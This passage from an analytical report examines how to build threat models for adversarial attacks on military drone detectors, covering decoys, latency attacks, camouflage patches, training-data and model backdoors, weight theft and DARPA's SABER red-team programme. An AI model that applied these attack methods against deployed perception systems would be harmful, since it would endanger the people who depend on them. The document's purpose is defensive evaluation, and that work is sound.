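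Russia has used decoys to saturate Ukrainian air defences. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* explains that Russia designed the original Gerbera drone as a cheap decoy to overwhelm and confuse them. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* gives the Ukrainian General Staff's figures for 22 to 28 November 2026, when Russia launched more than 1,900 drones, including armed Shaheds, Gerberas and a decoy called Parody. Ukraine shot down or jammed about 83% of them, stopping 77.4% of the 1,126 jet-powered Shaheds and 91% of the slower drones, which included the decoys.

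The 91% is hard to interpret because shooting down an armed drone is a success for the defence, but a decoy has partly succeeded once somebody fires at it. The figures imply that Ukraine stopped roughly 700 of the slower drones that week. They do not show how many of these were decoys, or how many Ukraine jammed, possibly without using ammunition. Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* also combines decoys with weapons in its count of at least 57,549 long-range drones from January to October.

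Telling Russia's Gerbera decoys from Shaheds is becoming less useful to the defender. When every Gerbera was unarmed, a system that could do this would have saved ammunition. But according to The Kyiv Independent, Ukrainian military intelligence has examined an enlarged Gerbera with a 25-kilogram warhead. Now the system also has to tell the enlarged model from the original, or crews have to treat both as dangerous.

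Armed drones can also overload a defence by number. La Nación's *Russia fends off swarms of Ukrainian drones a day* reports a Russian claim to have shot down 1,336 Ukrainian drones in one night, which nobody could verify independently. Thomas Withington, an air-defence analyst quoted in the article, estimates that about 10% usually get through, so more launches mean more hits even when the defence is not saturated in the strict sense. Saturation would raise that share, because defenders who are out of missiles or time cannot engage the next drone.

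These figures show that armies build decoys in large numbers and that opponents fire at them, but none of them isolates an error by recognition software. To measure how decoys affect a model, a tester would have to record the model's detections of real and dummy vehicles separately, before any reviewer intervenes.

### Slowing the detector down

False objects can also overload the computer. Many detectors first propose a large number of candidate boxes, often several for the same object. A step called non-maximum suppression then keeps the most confident box, deletes others that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the boxes that remain. In the worst case it compares every pair, which takes n × (n − 1) / 2 comparisons for n candidates. That is 4,950 comparisons for 100 candidates and about 200 million for 20,000.

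*Overload* (2023) exploits this step by altering an image so that the detector proposes as many candidates as possible. The researchers tested the attack on two small versions of the YOLOv5 detector, running on an Nvidia Jetson NX, a computer compact enough for a drone or robot. For more than 90% of the images, the larger version proposed over 20,000 false candidates out of a possible 25,200. It normally took about 16 milliseconds per image, and the attack made it take about 13 times as long on average, which would cut its speed from around 60 images a second to about five.

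Later tests make the threat look smaller. Monteuuis and colleagues re-examined four such attacks, including *Overload*, on 15 detectors, as described in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes of YOLO, so an attacker would have to know exactly which detector he faced. Newer versions also pass fewer candidates to the slow step, at most 8,000 in YOLOv8 compared with 25,000 in YOLOv5. Monteuuis and colleagues calculated that the attacks could not cause a delay of even 100 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Gu and colleagues point out that this conclusion is based on timings with artificial boxes, and that the re-examination did not test a projector-based attack whose inventors report delays of up to 8.1 seconds.

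Some newer detectors do without non-maximum suppression, which moves the problem to the tracker. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) flooded trackers with false detections while the detector ran at its normal speed. The attacker had white-box knowledge and altered the images digitally. Within the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack made the whole system at most 1.47 times slower with the most common tracker tested, and the system still finished every frame in time for 30 frames a second. At 32/255, four times that budget, the attack made the system 13.5 times slower with another tracker, and the system missed every deadline.

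The researchers also tried capping the number of detections the tracker accepts. The cap restored most of the speed but excluded some genuine detections, much as the reviewers' higher threshold would discard real vehicles along with decoys.

Slowing the system looks like a poor choice for the truck's crew, because these attacks mostly require digital access and exact knowledge of the detector. Slowing also matters only when the answer is needed at once, as when a drone steers towards a moving target by its own detections. An analyst who searches recorded video overnight can tolerate a system that runs 13 times slower.

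## Cost and time as limits on the attacker

The truck's crew has two days, little money and no engineers. A threat model can state these limits directly by specifying the attacker's money, skill, equipment and time instead of capping how much each pixel may change. The attacker may then change the image by any amount those resources allow.

### A stop sign on the ground

Gilmer and colleagues use the example of a stop sign to show why an attacker's cost and time matter. Papers on adversarial examples often describe an attacker who alters a sign slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. Designing the alteration takes effort and expertise, and it may fail against the model in a real car. The same attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no machine learning and works in any light, at any distance and from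 any angle.

This attacker solves a different problem from the one in the perturbation game:

maximise over a: the chance that action a achieves the goal, subject to cost(a) ≤ B

Here B is the total money and time the attacker can spend. Knocking over a sign takes almost no money or time, but it changes nearly all the pixels that showed the sign, which would exceed most perturbation budgets.

If an attacker knocks down a road sign, a model that reports no standing sign is correct. Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on adversarial examples may be missing something important about a system's security if an attacker can reach his goal more easily without causing a labelling error. Designers of self-driving cars already have to allow for missing signs, since the wind also blows them down.

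A computed sticker can still be a better choice than knocking over a sign if the attacker wants a lasting effect or has many signs to alter. A road crew will soon put a fallen sign back up, while a subtle sticker might stay for months. The attacker also pays for the sticker's design only once. If the design costs F and each of n copies costs c, the cost per copy is F/n + c. Suppose the design costs $30,000 and each sticker $20, while knocking over a sign costs $50 in time and risk (all invented figures). The sticker becomes cheaper beyond 1,000 signs, provided that it works as well. A vandal wouldn't need that many copies of a pattern, but an army hiding thousands of trucks might.

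Parking a missile launcher in a barn might be the equivalent of knocking over the sign. The barn hides the launcher from the drone's camera without any computation, but the launcher cannot fire from inside. A comparison of attacks therefore has to include what the attacker can no longer do as well as what he spends.

For the same reason, a defence that an attacker can beat may still be useful. Gilmer and colleagues argue that malware detection software can be worth having despite its errors if evading it forces the attacker to change something costly. A drone's model that misses every truck under a heavy net would score badly in an evasion test, but it might still force the enemy to stop and put up nets.

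### RAND's test with voice recordings

Zhang and colleagues compared simple attacks on speech recordings with computed ones. In their scenario, Blue intercepts Red's radio messages and uses software to identify who is speaking. Red may alter a message before sending it, but Red's own listener must still understand it. The team used clips of 100 Mandarin speakers.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly | Percentage points lost |
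|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | – |
| Lower volume | 75% | 7 |
| Computed attack | 70% | 12 |
| Added static | 56% | 26 |
| Reduced sampling rate | 32% | 50 |

Reducing a recording's sampling rate (the number of times per second the sound is measured) did about four times as much damage as the computed attack. Zhang and colleagues add that even a 10% cut lowers accuracy significantly, although people cannot hear the difference.

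The comparison is unfair to the computed attack, because Carlini and Wagner designed it to fool transcription software, not software that identifies speakers. The RAND team found that the attack could succeed every time against a transcription model. In one clip, the software transcribed "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", although the recording sounded unchanged.

A later attack, FAKEBOB, does target speaker recognition. Zhang and colleagues cite success rates of 70% to 100% over the air, and 34% to 68% when the attack was used on other models. These rates can't be converted into the accuracies in the table, and many such tests take place in a quiet room with the microphone next to the loudspeaker. Still, a computed attack on the right kind of model might have done better than static.

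The attack on transcription took about a minute of computing per second of audio, so a 30-second message would take half an hour. Obtaining the model and getting the altered sound through a radio link intact were harder than supplying the computing time. If a threat model limited only the attacker's money and time, almost anyone could carry out this attack under it, so a threat model also has to limit the attacker's knowledge and access.

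The changes that took little effort were easier to notice. When the team plotted statistical summaries of the clips, the quiet, static-filled and low-rate recordings formed separate groups, while those with the computed attack were much harder to distinguish. Blue could also train its software on several sampling rates, or convert every recording to the lowest rate before processing it, so the attack that takes the least effort might stop working soon after Blue discovered it.

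Zhang and colleagues advise the Department of Defense to estimate what an attack would cost Red and what a countermeasure would cost Blue. In an invented example, a new camouflage pattern costs Red $500 per truck, and retraining the model to recognise it costs Blue $20,000. With 10 trucks, Red pays $5,000 for each new pattern, a quarter of what Blue pays to respond. With 100 trucks, Red pays $50,000, and Blue can respond for less than half of that.

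### Attack potential in points

An attacker is limited by time and skill as well as money, and a tester needs some way to combine the three. Evaluators using the Common Criteria, a set of international standards for testing the security of computer products, rate an attack by the effort it requires, known as its attack potential. They score five factors and add up the points.

O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, lists the lowest and highest points for each factor. (GlobalPlatform is an industry association for secure devices.) The last two columns of the table rate two versions of an invented patch attack. In both, several specialists compute and print a patch for a truck in less than a week with ordinary equipment. They have the drone's stolen weights in the first version and only public models in the second.

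| Factor | Range of points | With stolen weights | With public models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (under a week) to 19 (over six months) | 1 | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several experts) | 8 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical) | 11 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built items) | 0 | 0 |
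| Total | 1 to 57 | 20 | 9 |

Most real attacks fall between the extremes on some factors. Common Criteria (2025) lists corrections to the 2022 edition of the method, so an evaluator should take the intermediate values from the current version.

The stolen weights account for more than half of the first total. In RAND's image test, though, an attacker without inside knowledge caused about 85% of the damage that an attacker with it did. If patches behaved the same way, the 9-point version would achieve most of the effect of the 20-point version. The lowest-scoring successful attack determines a product's resistance, so the drone would be vulnerable to an attacker who can manage 9 points. If a bedsheet on the roof also worked, an attacker would need only 1 point.

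An evaluator could dispute the zero for opportunity. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) defines the window of opportunity as the period in which the attacker has access to the product under evaluation. Here that product is the drone, which the crew never touches, although the crew has unlimited access to its own truck. Rating access to the drone as difficult would add 10 points, raising the totals to 30 and 19. The definition suits a payment card held by a thief better than a camera that observes the attacker from above, so a military version of the method would need its own rule for opportunity.

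The evaluator must also decide whether to count the time spent stealing the weights. If the theft took over six months, the first total would rise from 20 to 38 points, even though making the patch took less than a week.

The smart-card version of the method separately scores two stages of an attack, identification, which is finding a weakness and developing the attack, and exploitation, which is using it. This division fits patches well because identification may require several experts, but once they have a pattern, an untrained crew can print it and attach it to a truck. The exploitation score shows how hard it is to equip each additional truck.

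O'Donoghue complains that people apply the smart-card method to products it was never meant for, and that the method hardly covers attacks with several parts. In his example, an attack on the protected area of a Qualcomm processor combined four weaknesses, each of which scored only 6 to 8 points for identification. Adding the scores gives 24 to 32, but one expert with one computer might have found all four, and the sum would count that expert and computer four times.

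A military attack may take several steps. For example, a spy may steal a model's weights, engineers may use them to compute a pattern, and a crew may paint it on a truck. The evaluator needs to rate the cost and time of the whole sequence, counting people and equipment shared between steps only once.

A rating can also become outdated. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic in estimating how long it takes to find and exploit a weakness. If an agent lets one engineer do in a day what used to take a team of experts two months, the score falls even though the product has not changed.

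The total determines a category. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from Sweden's defence procurement agency FMV, lists five: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High. An evaluator testing resistance to Basic attackers does not consider attacks that require Moderate potential or more, but reports any remaining weaknesses that require Enhanced-Basic potential to exploit. A military tester could do the same. If a drone only has to withstand crews with two days and a hardware shop, the tester would not fail it over an attack that requires a print workshop, but would report the attack.

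### Feasibility ratings for cars

The car industry has adapted the same method. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes how ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, rates the feasibility of an attack. One permitted approach uses the five factors above, which come from ISO/IEC 18045, the ISO edition of the Common Criteria method.

The result is one of four feasibility grades, ranging from high for an attack that takes little effort to very low for one that takes a very great effort. Covering a truck with a tarpaulin would probably be rated high, and spending a year breaking into a ground station would be rated low or very low.

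The two schemes also have different uses. A Common Criteria rating shows how capable an attacker the product can withstand, which an army needs to know when choosing between drones. The car standard rates each attack path, meaning the sequence of steps that leads to the attacker's goal, so it helps engineers who are improving a drone decide which path to close first.

In either scheme, a single result can hide what limits the attacker. Under the Common Criteria point system, an attack that takes a layman more than six months, using public information and standard equipment, scores 19. One that takes several experts less than a week but requires critical knowledge scores 20. Replacing the drone's model every three months might stop the first attack but would do little against the second. Guarding the weights would help only against the second. A developer therefore needs the five separate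 scores as well as the total.

### DARPA's score

Neither rating measures how much damage an attack does. For SABER, its battlefield red-team programme, DARPA combines damage, time and cost in one number. Bastian calls it the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. In the first SABER exercise, the system is a self-driving ground vehicle and its performance is its average speed. If an attack slowed the vehicle from 20 to 12 km/h, P would be 0.6. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights a, b and c add up to 1. A higher score means a more effective red team.

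The cost of an attack includes computing and research as well as printing a patch. DARPA told bidders that it would measure the computing resources they used and that their research costs would affect the score.

The table compares three options with invented values for performance (P), time (T) and cost (C). The fourth column of numbers uses equal weights, and the last uses 0.8 for performance and 0.1 each for time and cost.

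| Option | P | T | C | Score, equal weights | Score, weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.92 |
| Intrusion into the network | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.67 | 3.13 |
| Doing nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.25 |

With equal weights, the patch scores no better than doing nothing, and the intrusion scores worse than both, although it removes 80% of the vehicle's performance. With the second set of weights, the intrusion scores best and doing nothing scores worst. If time and cost are weighted equally to each other, the intrusion scores better than the patch once the weight on performance exceeds 0.6.

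An attack beats doing nothing only if:

a × (1 − P) > bT + cC

The left side is the weighted damage and the right side is the weighted effort. With equal weights, the patch does 0.4 of damage for 0.4 of effort, so it only breaks even. That may be a sensible result for an attacker deciding how to spend a small budget. A defender should still count the patch as harmful, because the vehicle has lost 40% of its speed.

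The score also depends on how time and cost are scaled, which DARPA planned to settle after the first, baseline experiment of each exercise. If the testers add a much slower and more expensive attack to the comparison and double the maximum for both time and cost, the patch's T and C fall by half, to 0.15 and 0.05, even though the patch and the vehicle are unchanged. With equal weights, the patch's score rises from 3.0 to 3.75, and it now beats doing nothing.

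SABER expects its red team to raise the score by 40% over each exercise. For the invented patch, that means a rise from 3.0 to 4.2. The team could achieve this by cutting T and C from a combined 0.4 to about 0.11, without slowing the vehicle any further. That would be progress for a red team that wants to work faster and more cheaply, but someone who saw only the score could mistake it for a more damaging attack.

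Bastian also proposes the inverse of the score as a proxy for operational security risk. Under the formula, this inverse falls as attacks become more effective, so a low value must mean high risk.

The weights can reflect real needs. An enemy preparing one decisive assault would care mostly about damage, while one who has to hide supply trucks every day would give more weight to time and cost. Bastian allows the weights to differ between the two exercises, depending on how the armed forces would use each system. But scores with different weights are not comparable, and testers who chose the weights after seeing the results could rank either attack first. They can avoid both problems by fixing the weights in advance and publishing P, T and C separately. This would also suit Bastian's stated aim of revealing trade-offs between several workable attacks instead of finding a single best one.

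### Preparation and time in place

ARTE counts the time needed to produce and deliver an attack but has no term for how long the attack keeps working. A threat model should separate three periods: the preparation before the attack, the time the attack is in place and operating, and how long it remains effective before the defender adapts.

Attacks that take more work to prepare often take less work to keep up. Suppose painting a truck takes 40 hours of work and nothing afterward, while a laser takes 10 hours to set up and two people to aim it whenever a drone is overhead (these figures are also invented). For a single two-hour crossing under observation, the paint takes 40 hours of work and the laser 14. Over 100 hours of observation, the paint still takes 40 hours of work, but the laser takes 210. The two require equal work at 15 hours of observation.

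The attacker's deadline matters as well as his total budget. A crew that learns at noon that a drone will arrive at four cannot use a pattern that takes a week to compute, even if the pattern is free. It might have used one prepared months earlier. A tester should therefore specify how much warning the attacker gets and which materials he already has when it comes.

### How long an attack keeps working

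Zhang and colleagues divide the defender's response into steps and estimate how long each takes:

| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Notice the attack | Highly variable, depending on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts |
| Develop software patches, countermeasures and new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Install a software update | Hours |
| Train personnel | Weeks |

These estimates suggest that the first step, noticing the attack, often has the most effect on how long the attack lasts. If Blue takes 30 days to notice an attack, 10 to develop a countermeasure and one to install it, the attack lasts 41 days. Halving the development time would save five days, while halving the time to notice the attack would save 15.

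Zhang and colleagues think it is often trivial to update a model against a particular attack once Blue has found it, and they even say that such attacks work only once after discovery. Their retraining against radar reflectors supports the first claim, but a real opponent could change the attack as soon as it stopped working.

Gilmer and colleagues explain that the defender has the advantage of moving second if the attacker always uses the same method and that method does not depend on the defender's model. The defender can then collect examples of the attacks and train a new model on them. If the attacker instead computes each new pattern from the defender's latest model, the defender has no fixed set of examples to train on, and the attacker can respond to every update with new patterns. But he needs access to each new version to do this, so stealing one set of weights may help him only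 until the next update.

How often the attacker has a working pattern depends on both sides' speed. If Blue takes L days to defeat a pattern and Red takes D days to replace it, the share of time in which Red has a working pattern is:

share = L / (L + D)

| Red's time to replace a pattern | Share of time with a working pattern, if L is 41 days |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 93% |
| 30 days | 58% |
| 90 days | 31% |

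The formula assumes that Red notices at once when a pattern fails and only then starts work on the next one. A truck's crew usually can't see what the drone detects, so Red may keep using a useless pattern for weeks. On the other hand, Red could prepare several patterns in advance and switch between them before Blue adapts.

Repainting also takes resources each time. Zhang and colleagues think an enemy is unlikely to keep repainting a patch the size of a football field if Blue can detect it within a few days. The same enemy might replace a small sheet on a truck's roof every week.

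In Ukraine, both armies responded to jamming by using drones controlled through fibre-optic cables. Units could not make this change with a software update, because they had to obtain new drones and learn to fly them with a cable. Jammers become less useful as these drones spread.

Some responses take much longer. The US government knew in the 1990s that outsiders could intercept the Predator's unencrypted video, and militants in Iraq could still watch it in 2009. RAND's estimate of days to weeks is plausible for a weakness in the model, which developers can retrain, but too short for one in a radio, a camera or an aircraft already in service. An attacker who wants an effect that lasts for years may do better with a weakness in the equipment, even if it takes longer to find.

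## A complete threat model, and whether it can replace perturbation budgets

An army deciding whether to rely on the surveillance drone can describe its opponents in one table, with a row for each access class. The table below is for an opponent who wants to drive trucks along the road the drone is watching. A pass is one flight over a truck. The entries on who could have each kind of access, and on cost and time, are the author's rough judgements, not published findings.

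| Access class | Who could have it | Knowledge needed | Goal | Rough cost and time | What a test would measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Any truck's crew | None for paint or a cover; the weights or a similar model for a computed pattern | Evasion, misidentification | Under $1,000 and two days for paint; perhaps $50,000 and a month for a first computed pattern | Passes in which the reviewer never receives the truck, compared with a bare truck and one under a plain sheet |
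| Scene | A crew that stays in one place, or a unit that holds the ground | Roughly what sets off an alert | Evasion, saturation | Hundreds to thousands of dollars per decoy, and days to place them | Reviewers' waiting time, and real trucks they reach too late |
| Sensor channel | A specialist unit within sight of the drone | The type of sensor | Evasion by blinding | $1,000 to $100,000, and weeks to prepare | Length of the unusable video, and whether operators send another drone |
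| Data link | An electronic-warfare unit for blocking; an intelligence service for altering | Radio frequencies for blocking; the data format and a way past authentication for altering | Any of the three | Thousands of dollars and days for blocking; over $1 million and months for altering | Time until the defenders notice, and trucks missed by then |
| Training data | An intelligence service, or anyone who controls a public source of images the developers use | Which data the developers use | Evasion or misidentification through a backdoor | Under $1,000 to over $1 million; months before any effect | Altered images that reach training, and misses with and without the trigger |
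| Model | An insider at a supplier, or an intelligence service | The file format and the developers' checks | Evasion or misidentification through a backdoor | Over $1 million, and months to years | Whether the checks catch the altered file, and misses with and without the trigger |

Every opponent with a truck has the access in the first row, and most have some of the access in the second while the truck stays in one place. Tampering with the model or altering data on the link is realistic mainly for a state. An army that expects to fight a militia could therefore spend most of its testing money on paint, covers and decoys, and address model and data tampering by inspecting its suppliers and networks.

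The first row counts passes instead of frames and includes a plain sheet as a control, to separate the effect of a computed pattern from the effect of covering alone.

### Attacks that use more than one row

Testing the rows one at a time would miss attacks that combine them. Suppose ordinary paint hides a truck from a drone in 20% of passes, and a pattern computed from the model's weights hides it in 50%. A test in which the painters can't see the weights would measure the 20% rate. A test of whether an enemy can copy the weights would find no missed trucks, because copying a file doesn't change what the drone sees. Only a test in which one team recovers the weights and another uses them to paint the truck would find the 50% rate.

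A captured drone also helps every crew at once. The army's drones will miss a truck in about 20 passes out of 100 if the enemy hasn't recovered readable weights, and in about 50 if it has. If the chance of recovery in a given year is 10%, the average is 23 passes out of 100, but the army will face one of the two rates, not the average, and may not find out which.

SABER, DARPA's red-team programme for battlefield AI, calls such combinations AI kill chains. In its call for proposals, DARPA defines an AI kill chain as a sequence of steps that uses one or more kinds of attack to manipulate an AI system's output and so degrade or stop the system. Stealing a model's weights to improve a later attack counts as a step. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian, the programme's manager, says that people know of separate ways to attack these systems but have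 not fully explored how an adversary could combine them.

The programme's documents seem to differ on what the attackers receive at the start. According to DARPA's call for proposals, the red team gets no passwords, pre-installed backdoors or model weights before the attack. However, DARPA told bidders that it would provide different levels of information about the target system, including white-box access, to examine their effect.

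The team can follow both plans by receiving the weights in some runs and having to steal them in others. The first kind of run measures how much the weights help an attacker, and the second measures how hard they are to get. In the invented case above, the 50% comes from a run of the first kind and the 10% from many runs of the second. An army needs both figures to decide how much to spend on protecting the weights.

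### Adding a second sensor

Suppose the army adds a thermal camera to the drone. Paint that confuses the ordinary camera may look uniform to the thermal one, so the crew now has to control the truck's temperature as well as its colour. Both are forms of control over the target, but they need different materials and skills. An intruder who altered the ordinary camera's video would have to break into a second system, unless both feeds pass through the same computer. If the army adds radar, a crew without suitable reflectors might have to interfere with the sensor channel, which is a new kind of access.

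This is why Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend combining sensors, but they warn that a badly designed fusion system can fail on all of its sensors.

A simple voting rule shows how much the design matters. Suppose the drone has three sensors, and an attack on each has an independent 30% chance of working. The rule sets how many sensors must detect an object before the system reports it.

| Sensors that must detect the object | Sensors the attacker must fool to hide a truck | Chance of hiding it if he attacks all three | Sensors he must fool to create a false truck |
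|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 3 | 2.7% | 1 |
| Any two | 2 | 21.6% | 2 |
| All three | 1 | 65.7% | 3 |

Under the last rule, three sensors are worse than one, because a single sensor misses the truck only 30% of the time. A designer might still choose that rule to reduce false alarms. The first rule makes hiding very difficult but lets an attacker fake a truck by fooling only the sensor that is easiest to deceive. RAND studied only hiding, so its advice to combine sensors is less well supported when the enemy wants to overwhelm reviewers with false targets.

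The 2.7% also depends on the sensors failing independently. A thick insulating cover might hide a truck from both cameras, and bad weather can weaken several sensors together. Many fusion systems are neural networks with no explicit voting rule, so testers have to find out by experiment which sensor matters most, for example by switching off one at a time and counting the trucks the system misses.

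DARPA has made combined sensors part of SABER. When a bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, DARPA replied that the red team would need to consider effects on several.

### SABER's two exercises

SABER plans to attack two kinds of machine that drive or fly themselves, which DARPA says could enter service within one to three years. The table combines information from Bastian's presentation to bidders and the call for proposals.

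| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Red team's aim | Lower its average speed on the way to a goal | Make its reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
| Likely sensors | Ordinary and thermal cameras, lidar, radar, satellite navigation | Ordinary camera, perhaps a thermal one |
| Movement | Along predictable paths | In three dimensions, with an approach from any direction |
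| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

The ground vehicle has more sensors to fool, but the attackers can predict where it will pass and prepare that place. The drone has fewer sensors, but the attackers do not know which direction it will come from. If the drone proves easier to defeat, the comparison will not show whether that was because of its smaller set of sensors, its different mission or something else.

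Each exercise has four experiments of about a week each. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment to set a baseline, and contractors supply new tools for the other three. The team can attack any part of the system, from its surroundings to the model's retraining, as long as the attack works through the AI.

DARPA also accepts attacks in which the model's output is correct but a weakness in later software stops the system, provided the attacker intended that result. The cardboard boxes that make a self-driving car stop on an empty road might qualify. DARPA will also consider how an attack affects a human supervisor's decisions, which a test of the model alone would omit.

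No results from either exercise were public by October 2026. The programme started later than the early November 2025 date DARPA had told bidders to expect. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) dates that company's contract to February 2026. Kitware (2026), a software company that will develop physical attacks for SABER, announced a two-year contract on 4 May and said its part in the field tests was still to come. If the schedule is counted from February, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. If it is counted from May, each date would be three months later.

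The public may not see the results even then. Participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance or higher, and DARPA must approve any publication in advance. The results would also fill only some of the rows in the drone's threat model. A lower average speed is weak evidence of whether a truck can hide, and neither main measure records how long reviewers take to clear a queue of alerts.

### The argument for replacement

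The case for building threat models on access, and not on perturbation budgets, has three premises:

1. A security test should measure what real attackers can do.
2. What attackers can do depends on which parts of the perception chain they can reach.
3. Perturbation budgets match almost no real access.

The three premises imply that armies should build their threat models on access, but not that they should stop testing against perturbation budgets, because a test can be useful without being a threat model. A crash test drives a car into a concrete block at a set speed. Few drivers ever hit such a block, but the result still helps buyers compare cars. The argument for replacing budgets entirely needs a fourth premise, that armies learn nothing else from budget tests that would justify running them.

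### Cheap tests and comparable scores

The main objection to the first premise is that budget tests find fragile models cheaply. A developer can run one overnight on a computer, while a field trial needs trucks, drones and a range. Suppose an army has 20 candidate models and a field trial costs $40,000 per model. Dropping the ten with the lowest robust accuracy before the trials would cut the total from $800,000 to $400,000, plus the small cost of computing.

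That saving is worthwhile only if robust accuracy predicts field performance. If the two were unrelated, dropping ten of the 20 would discard the best field performer half the time. The evidence for a link is thin. In digital patch tests by Kimhi and colleagues, adversarial training clearly helped a classifier against a small patch but cut the success of a larger one by only three percentage points. Those tests compared one pair of models and involved no printed patches or vehicles. A tester could get better evidence by ranking a dozen detectors by robust accuracy and again by how often they miss real painted trucks.

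Until someone does that, an army could use the budget test to look for faults but should be careful about choosing a model by its score. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so the model with the best score may be worse at finding trucks that nobody has tried to hide.

A second objection is that access-based tests give no single score. In an invented example, model A misses a truck in 10% of passes when the crew uses ordinary paint and in 50% when it uses a pattern computed from the weights. Model B misses it in 20% and 25%. If q is the chance that the enemy has the weights, the expected shares are:

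A: 10% + 40% × q

B: 20% + 5% × q

A is better when q is below about 29%, and B is better above that. An army that keeps the model in a guarded ground station should probably buy A, and one that flies it over enemy territory should consider B. A single score would have to assume the same q for both armies, so one of them would buy the wrong model.

Researchers still need results they can compare, and access-based tests can provide some. A testing body could publish specifications for a few standard attackers, such as a crew with two days and access to a hardware shop, and for the paint, truck and flight paths used in the tests. Each model would then have a score against each attacker. The remaining difficulty is cost, because every laboratory would need access to similar trucks and drones instead of just downloading a set of test images.

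### Incomplete lists and changing access

In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian supports the second premise by arguing that testing has focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, sensors, data pipeline or links between components.

One objection is that no list of an attacker's access is ever complete. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeated black-and-white stripes in the surroundings make software misjudge the distance to an obstacle. Earlier researchers had overlooked this weakness, so a threat model from the summer of 2026 would probably not have mentioned stripes.

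The finding adds a technique but no new access class, since anyone who puts up stripes near a road controls the scene. The six classes follow the path from the target to the reviewer, so any attack that changes what the system reports, except an attack through people, has to enter somewhere along that path. But testing can be incomplete even when the list of classes is complete, because a tester can try 50 arrangements of objects beside a road and miss the 51st. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that no change within a perturbation budget will work, but a list of access classes doesn't by itself allow such a proof.

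An attacker's access also changes during a war. An enemy may capture a drone, break into a supplier or lose the hill it used to aim a laser. In Ukraine, the spread of drones controlled through fibre-optic cables has left many jammers without radio access. A threat model could therefore become wrong within two months.

A perturbation budget stays the same when the enemy's access changes, but only because it never described that access. Access-based results can remain useful after such a change if the testers ran each attack at several levels of knowledge. An army that loses a drone could then look up the white-box result it already has and decide the same day whether to keep flying. It would need a new trial only for access it had not tested. Testers would also list, next to each row, the events that would make the entry out of date.

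### Whether the budget is a worst case

The third premise includes the word "almost" because budgets do match some real access. For example, an intruder who can alter live video might keep his changes faint so that the recording looks normal if someone checks it later. This case is a small part of the data-link row.

A defender of perturbation budgets can accept this and still argue that using them is prudent. The attacker in the standard perturbation game knows every weight and can change every pixel, which is far more than a truck's crew can know or do. On this argument, a model that withstands the stronger attacker will also withstand the crew.

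This is wrong because the budget limits the size of each change the stronger attacker can make, while the crew has no such limit. Gilmer and colleagues showed that a handwritten-digit model that nobody had broken within its budget lost all its robustness to large changes in the background. The attacker in the perturbation game can change more of the input than the crew can, but can change any one point much less, so neither attacker represents the worst the other can do.

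Removing the perturbation budget would make the test useless for choosing between models. An attacker with full control of every pixel could replace the picture with an empty road, where no model could find a truck, so every model would score zero. A worst-case test has to exclude some attacks to be informative, and the dispute is over which ones.

The prudent assumption is still useful within a row. A tester can assume that the crew has the model's weights, the best printer and a month to prepare, but can alter only the truck. DARPA similarly treats earlier laboratory results as an upper bound that attacks may or may not reach in practice. That bound applies only to the kind of attack the researchers tried, so a high success rate for patches doesn't set an upper limit for decoys.

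### Formal constraints on realistic attacks

Some researchers have tried to keep the precision of a budget while describing what an attacker can really change. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2020) does this for Android malware. A detector in this setting receives a list of numbers calculated from the program, not the program itself, much as the drone's model receives pixel values and not a truck. An attacker may know which numbers would fool the detector but have no working program that produces them.

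They therefore define the attack on the object, not on the numbers:

find a change T such that Model(F(T(z))) is the answer the attacker wants

Here z is the original object, T(z) is the changed object, and F is the process that turns an object into the model's input. The change T also has to satisfy four constraints, which translate to the truck fairly directly:

- The attacker must have the change available. The crew can paint its truck but cannot repaint the sky.
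- The object must keep its function. The truck must still drive and carry its load.
- The result must look plausible to a person. How strict this should be depends on whether a reviewer will see the picture.
- The effect must survive processing. For the drone, that includes distance, blur, resizing and compression.

A perturbation budget is then a special case in which z is already an image, F leaves it unchanged, and the attacker can make any change with a norm below ε. An army could keep budget tests for the intruder who adds faint noise and use other constraints for the other rows.

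The method worked well for software. Using a collection of about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues evaded both a well-known detector and a hardened version of it, and needed only minutes on average to alter a program. Searching for T automatically is harder for trucks. A computer can apply thousands of changes to a program and calculate each result exactly. To test changes to paint, it must replace F with a simulation of light, weather and the camera, and trials with printed patches show that such simulations can be badly wrong.

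### Proofs against patches of limited size

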